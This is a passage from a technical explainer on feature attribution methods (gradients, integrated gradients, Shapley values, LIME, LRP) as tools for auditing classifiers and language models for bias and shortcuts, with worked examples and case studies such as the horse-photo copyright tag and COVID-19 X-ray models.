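# Feature attribution as an audit tool: finding bias and errors in classifiers and language models

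## What attribution scores are and what an audit asks of them

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a number for each part of that input, such as each word of a comment, each pixel of an X-ray, or each field of a loan application. This attribution score represents how much that part influenced the output. People who work with images tend to call it saliency.

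An audit is a systematic check of an AI system against some claim or standard. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes auditors who work inside the organisation from those outside it, and treats black-box access (the ability to feed in inputs and read the outputs) as the minimum an auditor needs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, so auditors can use attribution methods that need the model's internals as well as those that don't. With either kind of method, auditors broadly want to find out whether the model reaches its outputs by acceptable means.

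### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a website filters comments with a toxicity model that looks only at whether a text contains the words "gay" and "man". Its raw output $z$ is the log-odds of toxicity, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$, and the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it back:

$$z = -2 + 1.5\,[\text{gay}] + 0.5\,[\text{man}] + 1.0\,[\text{gay and man}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the text contains the word or words, and 0 otherwise. Only four kinds of text exist for this model.

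| Text contains | Log-odds $z$ | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| "man" only | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| "gay" only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "gay man" | 1.0 | 0.73 |

"Gay man" is not an insult, so a model that gives it a 73% chance of being toxic has a defect. The two words together raise the log-odds of toxicity by 3.0, from −2.0 to 1.0. "Gay" alone adds 1.5 and "man" alone adds 0.5. The remaining 1.0 is an interaction that appears only when both words are present, and nothing in the model determines which word it should be attributed to. The methods below disagree mostly because they handle this interaction differently.

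### Ways to score a word

The cheapest score is the gradient, the slope of the output $f$ with respect to feature $i$ of the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if the feature changed a little. If the brackets in the toy model could vary smoothly, the slope for "gay" would be 1.5 + [man], which is 2.5 for this text, and the slope for "man" would be 0.5 + [gay], which is 1.5. Gradients can understate a feature's contribution where the function flattens, a problem called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the feature gets a score near zero even though it produced the whole increase.

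Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this is the weight times the value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that practitioners already look at this product when they debug a linear model. Both features equal 1 in "gay man", so the scores stay at 2.5 and 1.5. Saturation remains a problem.

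Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to get past the flat stretches. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method then moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

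With "neither word" as the baseline, both brackets rise together from 0 to 1. Along this path, the slope for "gay" is $1.5 + \alpha$, which averages 2.0, and the slope for "man" is $0.5 + \alpha$, which averages 1.0. These averages are the two words' scores, and they add up to 3.0, exactly the change in the output. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

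Occlusion needs no calculus. It removes or masks a feature and measures the change:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Removing "gay" takes the log-odds from 1.0 to −1.5, a score of 2.5. Removing "man" takes them to −0.5, a score of 1.5. The sum is 4.0, a full point more than there was to explain, because either deletion destroys the interaction and occlusion therefore charges it to both words. (That occlusion matches the gradient here is an accident of the toy model, which is linear in each word taken singly. In a real network the two usually part.)

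Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The auditor imagines adding the words to an empty text one at a time, notes how much the output rises with each, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a subset already in place, and $f(S)$ is the output when only $S$ is present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two words, averaging over the two possible orders gives each word half of the interaction. "Gay" adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so it gets 2.0. "Man" adds 0.5 or 1.5, so it gets 1.0.

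Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that among additive scores only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the scores add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what $f(S)$ means, that is, what the model should receive in place of a missing word. An exact calculation also needs every subset of the features, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most software estimates the scores by sampling.

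Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on "gay man" because the interaction is a plain product, but they don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is smaller and so determines the minimum, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

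LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works by imitation. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear model $h$ to the outputs. The coefficients of $h$ are the scores:

$$\min_h \sum_u \pi_x(u)\,\big(f(u) - h(u)\big)^2 + \Omega(h), \qquad \pi_x(u) = e^{-D(x,u)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $u$ is an altered copy, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\pi_x$ gives close copies more weight. The penalty $\Omega$ caps the number of words in the explanation. In the toy model, with no cap and equal weight on all four texts, the fit gives "gay" 2.0 and "man" 1.0, but it predicts log-odds of 0.75 for "gay man", while the model's output is 1.0. If the empty text has less weight, as it should when close copies are favoured, the scores move towards 2.5 and 1.5. LIME's scores here therefore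 depend on the choice of the width $\sigma$. Lundberg and Lee found the one weighting under which this regression returns Shapley values exactly, and named the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

Attention weights are a different sort of thing. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, compute at every layer how much each token should draw on every other token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The weights are positive and sum to 1:

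$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the match between the token being updated and token $i$. Reading them as attribution scores costs nothing extra. However, the output $f$ appears nowhere in the formula, so a large weight gives no hint of which class the token favoured. And as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, observe, the network has usually mixed the tokens' representations together by the time it weighs them. A variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to trace them back to the input words. The toy model has no attention, and so no score of this kind.

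| Method | "gay" | "man" | Sum | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | white-box |
| Input times gradient | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | white-box |
| Integrated gradients | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | white-box |
| Occlusion | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | black-box |
| LIME | 2.0 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | black-box |
| Shapley values | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | black-box |

Every row ranks "gay" above "man", so an auditor who wants only a ranking could stop here. With real models, though, attribution methods can disagree on the ranking too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from a gradient method, the lowest from both LIME and input times gradient, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the model relies on actors' names could find support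 for either answer.

### Baseline, scale and sign

Some of this disagreement comes from settings rather than methods, and the baseline is the setting that matters most. Suppose the word "straight" has weight 0 in the toy model, and the baseline is "straight man" instead of the empty text. "Man" is now in both the baseline and the text, so it gets a score of 0, and "gay" gets the whole difference of 2.5. Both sets of scores are valid. The first explains why the text scores higher than an empty one, and the second explains why it scores higher than the same text about a straight man. The second comparison is often the one that matters for a bias audit.

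For text, common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average word embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word), or the model's symbol for an unknown or masked word. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions the model's average output and its output on an empty string as usual reference points for additive scores. A careless default can make a method miss important features. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) discusses integrated gradients on X-rays with an all-black baseline. Black pixels can mark a fracture, but the method scores them zero because they match the baseline.

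Methods that remove features face a similar choice. They can replace a removed feature with values drawn from elsewhere in the data, ignoring what the remaining features imply, or with values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey report an ongoing dispute over which is right for Shapley values. Suppose a loan model uses postcode but not race, in a city where the two are correlated. Race scores zero under the first approach, which accurately reflects the model's computation, but gets some credit under the second because an applicant's race helps predict their postcode. An auditor worried about proxies might well prefer the second approach, as long as she understands that it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

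Attribution scores also depend on the scale used for the model's output. In probabilities, occlusion gives "gay" a score of 0.55 and "man" 0.35, against a total rise of 0.61. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that log-odds suit LIME's linear fit better, because log-odds and linear functions can both take any value, but that the coefficients then describe something further from the model's actual decision.

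Scores can also be signed or unsigned. A signed score shows whether a word raised or lowered the output and by how much, while an unsigned score shows only the size of the effect. If a model that rates how harmful comments are treats "church" as evidence that a comment is harmless, the word gets a negative signed score. An unsigned score would not distinguish it from a word the model treats as evidence of harm. However, a method that produces signed scores has to get the direction right as well as the size.

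### From embeddings to words to a corpus

A network reads each token as an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, and gradient methods produce a score for every dimension. These scores then have to be combined into one score for the token. Suppose a token has three dimensions, scored 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.07, which suggests that the token hardly matters. The L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is 1.8 and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 1.2, which both suggest that it matters a good deal. The results differ because opposite effects cancel in the mean, while the norms ignore sign. Input times gradient normally takes the dot product of gradient and embedding, a sum in which opposite effects also cancel. Bastings and colleagues found published work using L1, L2 and the mean, all under the name "the gradient method".

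A text may also mention a group more than once, or with several words. Adding the scores of those words preserves completeness for methods that have it. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, a study of hate-speech detection, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) instead use the score with the largest absolute value. Sums and averages gave them similar results.

Combining attributions across a corpus is harder, and auditors need it most, because they want a list of the words that drive a model in general. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, explain why the obvious ways of doing this fail. They use a method called Anchor, which flags a word if the prediction usually stays the same when that word is kept and the rest of the text is changed at random. One approach scores a word by the square root of the number of times Anchor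 flags it. Suppose noise alone flags "the" in 100 of its 10,000 occurrences, while Anchor flags "disgusting" in 9 of its 10. "The" then scores 10 and "disgusting" only 3. Dividing the number of flags by the number of occurrences corrects the order (0.01 against 0.9), but then any word that occurs once and is flagged once scores a perfect 1.0, so rare words fill the top of the list. Mor and colleagues instead fit a small probabilistic model that lowers a word's score the more often it appears unflagged. They also report that the released Anchor code took almost two days to process 10,000 documents.

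Averaging signed scores can also hide a word's influence. If "man" raises the output in half of the texts and lowers it by similar amounts in the other half, its average score is near zero even though the model uses the word in every text. An auditor who wants to know how much a word matters should average the absolute values.

### What auditors look for

The most direct use of attribution is to check whether a model relies on words that name social groups. Wang and colleagues call these words sensitive tokens. A text's sensitive token reliance is the attribution score on these tokens, pooled as above. In "gay man", where "gay" is the sensitive token, the reliance is 2.5 by occlusion and 2.0 by Shapley values.

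Reliance is only a suspicion of bias. To measure bias in a single prediction, Wang and colleagues swap the group for another and see how far the prediction moves. They call the result individual unfairness:

$$\text{IU}(x) = \left|\, f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

Here $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the class the model predicted, $g$ is the group the text names, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same text with $g$ replaced by $g'$. In the toy model, swapping "gay" for "straight" lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.73 to 0.18, so individual unfairness is 0.55.

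That number equals the occlusion score on the probability scale, but only because "straight" has weight 0, so swapping it in has the same effect as deleting "gay". If "straight" had the same weights as "gay", including the interaction, the swap would change nothing. Individual unfairness would drop to 0, while occlusion would still give "gay" 2.5. A model can therefore rely heavily on a group word and still treat the groups alike. Individual unfairness can also miss differences among three or more groups, because it averages over the alternatives. If a sentence gets 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 depending on which of three religions it names, the version with 0.5 has an unfairness of 0, because the other two average 0.5. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between reliance and unfairness across many texts, which they call the fairness correlation. They found it generally high for the best methods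 and much weaker for some others.

Auditors also look for gaps between groups, such as lower accuracy or more false positives on comments about one group than on comments about another. Wang and colleagues measure disparity by summing each group's distance from the average across groups. If two groups have false-positive rates of 20% and 8%, the average is 14% and the disparity is 6 + 6 = 12 percentage points.

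A related fault is miscalibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed rates, so that out of all the comments it scores at 0.73, about 73% are in fact toxic. It is calibrated for a group if the same holds within that group:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{score} = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p$$

If a model gives 100 comments about gay men a toxicity score of 0.73 and human raters judge only 40 of them toxic, the model overstates the risk for that group by 33 percentage points, even if it is well calibrated overall. Measuring error gaps and miscalibration requires labelled data, and attribution scores measure neither. They can at most suggest where a gap comes from once someone has found it. Testing for individual unfairness doesn't require labels, only a sensible way to swap the words that name the group.

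The remaining target of an audit is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but should have no bearing on the task. Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a learned rule that should stop working once the data shift slightly. They cite film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME showed that it used "Posting", a word from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

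A list of word scores represents some shortcuts poorly. For example, the words in "3 out of 10" act as a shortcut only together and in that order, which a score on "3" does not show. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

### Faithfulness and its two usual tests

An audit assumes that attribution scores reflect what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a highlight on "disgusting" in a hostile comment looks convincing whether or not the word affected the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful,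 because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that a heatmap assumes each part of the input contributes independently. This assumption fails in the toy model because of a single interaction term, and it fails throughout a large network. Strict faithfulness is therefore probably impossible, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

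The usual tests delete words and watch the output. DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring words as the rationale $r$ and compute two numbers from the probability $f$ of the predicted class:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

If the rationale contains the words the prediction depends on, removing it should lower the model's score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only the rationale should change the score little, so low sufficiency is good, despite its name. With "gay" as the rationale for "gay man", comprehensiveness is 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. With "man" as the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.55. Both tests therefore correctly favour a method that ranks "gay" first.

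For longer texts, the tester must decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset, or repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. In both versions, a drop may reflect the strangeness of the input, because text with words removed is unlike what the model saw in training. The tests also resemble occlusion, so they somewhat favor it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a way of gaming the tests that raised the comprehensiveness of gradient scores on one dataset from 0.03 to 0.73 while the model's performance on the task stayed the same.

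### Auditors and end users

An auditor examines many predictions to judge a model. An end user, such as a clinician, a fraud analyst or a content moderator, decides one case at a time with the model's help. Ribeiro and colleagues made nearly the same distinction between trusting a model and trusting a prediction. Whether a person is an auditor or an end user depends on the decision they must make, not on their expertise or employer. When the toy model flags a comment containing "gay man", the moderator must decide whether to take that comment down. The auditor must decide whether the website should run the model at all, or what its developers must repair first.

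So the auditor and the moderator need different things from a score. The auditor can pool thousands of texts, which averages out random noise (though not a systematic error), and can test a suspicious word by swapping it and measuring how the model's output changes. If the word is a false lead, she loses an afternoon. The moderator sees one highlight, usually has no time to test it, and benefits only if it helps her tell the model's correct flags from its wrong ones.

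Boggust and colleagues found this difference when they interviewed nine users of saliency methods. A radiologist worried about methods that give slightly different maps on each run, since a small area of the image can decide a diagnosis. A model developer looking for spurious correlations liked the variation because each run might reveal another reason for the same prediction.

Faithfulness also matters differently to end users and auditors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. This would help an end user, who could recognize wrong predictions by their odd highlights. But an auditor who took the highlights as a record of what the model used would misunderstand the model.

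Researchers disagree about how useful attribution is as an audit tool. Some say it exposes defects that accuracy figures don't reveal. Others say it misleads, either by missing what a model really uses or by showing people what they expected to see. Some think the scores help auditors but not end users, and others think direct tests work better, such as swapping the word that names a group and measuring how the model's output changes.

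## The case for attribution: finding errors that accuracy hides

Advocates of attribution point out that the usual way of testing a classifier can miss shortcuts. Developers split their labelled data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Both parts come from the same source, so a shortcut in the first is normally in the second as well. Suppose a photo agency stamps its name on a fifth of the horse pictures in a collection and on nothing else. A model that recognises horses and a model that recognises the stamp will both get those pictures right. The two models differ only on pictures from elsewhere, which is where the developers want to use them. A heatmap, which shows the attribution scores over the input, would distinguish the models because the high scores would fall on the horse for one and on the stamp for the other.

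Ribeiro and colleagues make the same argument about leaked data. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. This would be hard to notice from reading the records and predictions, but easy to notice if an explanation listed the ID number among the reasons for a prediction.

### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

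Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice such things. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right, but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

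| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no control group. Every student saw the pictures twice. Nearly half thought of snow on the first look, and some of the others might have thought of it on the second without any help. The defect was also very easy to recognise, and later studies with planted defects used harder ones.

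The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" is better evidence in one respect, because nobody planted its defect. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version after removing many of the words that would not generalise, and tested both on 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity. The original scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup posts and 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would get 50%. The cleaned version scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning mostly picked the better one when they saw explanations from both side by side. In a further experiment, workers deleted words that looked irrelevant, and the resulting classifiers did better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. Each round of deletion took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took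 just under 11 minutes.

Testing on the web pages would have exposed the problem without attribution, but developers often don't have a second dataset, and they can't tell from a score of 57.3% which words to remove. Looking at mistakes may not be enough either. Ribeiro and colleagues point to an earlier study whose participants looked at many errors on the same newsgroup data without noticing what was wrong with it.

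### Questions the model barely used

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to question answering. The first network they tested answered 61.1% of questions about photographs correctly. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. When the team changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", the network still answered "very".

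Over the whole dataset, generic words such as "what", "how" and "there" tended to score highest, while nouns often scored close to zero. Mudrakarta and colleagues used this to predict what would make the network fail. They made three phrases with no content from high-scoring words and put them in front of every question. As a control, they did the same with three such phrases made from low-scoring words.

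| Phrase put before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| the three phrases above, combined | 19% |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| the three control phrases, combined | 46.9% |

This seems to me the most convincing design among the early studies, because it used the scores to make a prediction that could have failed. A tester without the scores might easily have tried "tell me", seen a modest drop in accuracy, and stopped there. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) repeated the test on a later system, Pythia, whose accuracy ranged from 47.8% with the mildest prefix to 38.2% with the most damaging one.

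A more famous result from the 2018 work is weaker than it sounds, because the word "color" adds only a little accuracy. When every word except "color" is removed from every question, the network keeps more than half of its original accuracy, but it keeps 44.3% of that accuracy with no question at all, because it can often guess from the photograph.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also found correct answers given for the wrong reasons. The second model they studied answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, as in a database query. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?" it chose the operation "first", which takes the top row. This gave the right answer only because the table was already sorted by medals. On a version of the dataset with altered tables, including reordered rows, the model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. Four empty phrases built from words with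 high attribution scores reduced accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for control phrases.

The third test concerned reading comprehension, where other researchers had fooled models by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 such attempts. The attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence left out a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. So the scores helped predict the model's behaviour here too, though they were far from enough to predict each case.

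### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

The stamped horse pictures at the start of this section are a real case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They were scored by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the true horse pictures above the rest. The two did almost equally well on horses, with 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older model.

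The team's heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method starts with the model's output and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a neuron with relevance 1.0 received 0.6 from one neighbour and 0.2 from another, the neighbours get relevance 0.75 and 0.25. When the process reaches the pixels, the pixel scores add up to the output.

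For the neural network, the scores fell on the horse and rider. For the older Fisher vector model, they often fell on the bottom left corner, where about 20% of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag from the same online archive. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. They called this reliance on the tag a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

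A person found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid, 20 by 20 in their experiments, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. Record the links in a matrix $W$, with a 1 for each linked pair, and the number of links per heatmap in a diagonal matrix $D$.
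4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ (in practice, of a normalised version). The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.
5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

For example, four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for several values near zero followed by a jump.

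For the Fisher vector model's horses, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, the tag on upright pictures, the tag on wide pictures, and show-jumping hurdles. Running the same procedure on the photographs instead of their heatmaps produced only one group, which suggests that the attribution scores added information beyond the raw data.

The team already knew about the tag, so finding it again was only a check. The new discovery was that the supposedly better neural network had learned to use the padding around pictures of aeroplanes. The network needs square inputs, so the developers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. People had examined heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. When the team changed the padding, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly.

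Heatmaps can also give evidence that a model isn't using a suspected shortcut. The neural network recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, which suggested that it was using the hurdles as another shortcut. But its heatmaps showed high scores on the jumping horses and the riders' knees, but not on the hurdles.

### Chest X-rays in the pandemic

In 2020 many groups announced models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups typically took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to audit them. The three researchers examined hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

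DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the common way, taking 112,120 negative X-rays from an American hospital and drawing the positives from 408 images in publications and on websites. Their second dataset came from one region of Spain and looked safer. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Models trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 when tested on the same dataset, but only 0.76 on the second. Models trained on the second dataset fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first. Models trained on the first dataset thus lost about 47% of their advantage over guessing, and those trained on the second lost about 60%.

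To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. Some high scores fell on the lungs, but others fell on parts of the image that radiologists don't use to diagnose COVID-19: the diaphragm, the edges, arrows, and the letters technicians add to mark left and right.

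The team then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the odds from about one in a million to about even. Only four of 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size raised them more. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, and no random swap lowered them as much. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds sharply. These results show that the letters and shoulders can greatly change the output for individual images, but not how much of the models' overall performance depends on them.

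The test on outside data first exposed the problem, and heatmaps then helped explain it. DeGrave and colleagues also argue that tests on outside data can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both old and new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a model can rely on it and still pass the test.

### The same errors without labels

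All these models learned from labelled examples. Many developers now start from a model someone else trained on unlabelled images, or on images paired with text, and add a small classifier on top. A shortcut in the original model can spread to every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with a variant of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It scores pairs of regions, one from each image. They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, using the same two sources of X-rays as DeGrave's first dataset. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP was 88.6% accurate overall, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on the American hospital's images, but it falsely flagged 40% of the negative images from the other source. The explanations attributed the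 similarity of positive images to printed text that appeared on both. An auditor who knew the sources could also have found the gap by splitting the accuracy by source, but the explanations didn't require that knowledge.

General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, represented two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner of both pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every truck picture, and the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This drop is modest, so an alarming heatmap doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy.

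They also studied a detector that checks factory products by comparing each image with images of faultless ones. Its pixel heatmaps looked mostly reasonable, with high scores on the defects and some unexplained scores in the background. They had to break the scores down by spatial frequency to find that much of the background contribution came from very fine detail. When they switched to a method of shrinking images that smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported reliance on irrelevant features in every detector it examined.

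### From single texts to a whole corpus

SpRAy works because a copyright tag sits in roughly the same place in many pictures. A word's position varies from text to text, so auditors of text models usually pool scores by word instead. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Tianlu Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-step procedure for this and reports tests of it on sentiment and other classifiers.

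The first step finds influential words. The team took attention weights, multiplied each by the probability of the predicted class, and gave it a plus sign if the prediction was positive and a minus sign if it was negative. They then averaged these numbers over all occurrences of a word $t$ to get $\bar a_t$, and computed

$$\hat I_t = \log\frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{t'} \bar a_{t'}} - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

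where $c_t$ is the number of occurrences and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for rare words. With $\lambda = 1$ and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 1.44 points and a word that occurs 100 times loses 0.22. The signs are a crude repair for the fact that attention has no direction. They come from the prediction for the whole text, so "terrible" counts as positive whenever it appears in a review that the model rates as positive.

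In the second step, the team ran the same model on another dataset and compared the results. "Great" should matter for both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" should matter only for films. The team rescaled the scores on each dataset to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one set from the other, and flagged words with a large difference as suspect.

This also flags legitimate words such as "delicious", which matters in restaurant reviews but rarely appears in film reviews. The third step therefore replaces each flagged word with synonyms and measures the change in accuracy. The meaning stays about the same, so a large change suggests a shortcut. In a complaint about a product that let bread go stale, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

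The comparison will not detect a shortcut that both datasets share. For example, "3 out of 10" would work equally well in film and restaurant reviews, so this procedure would probably class it as legitimate. The result therefore depends as much on the choice of the second dataset as on the attribution method.

### A hospital audit that starts from a word list

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) audit their model, which predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will go home the day after elective spine surgery. The data cover 1,956 surgical encounters at one academic medical centre, of which 438 ended in next-day discharge. The team worried that notes from the day of surgery already contain the answer, in phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". Filtering notes by timestamp does not remove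 these phrases.

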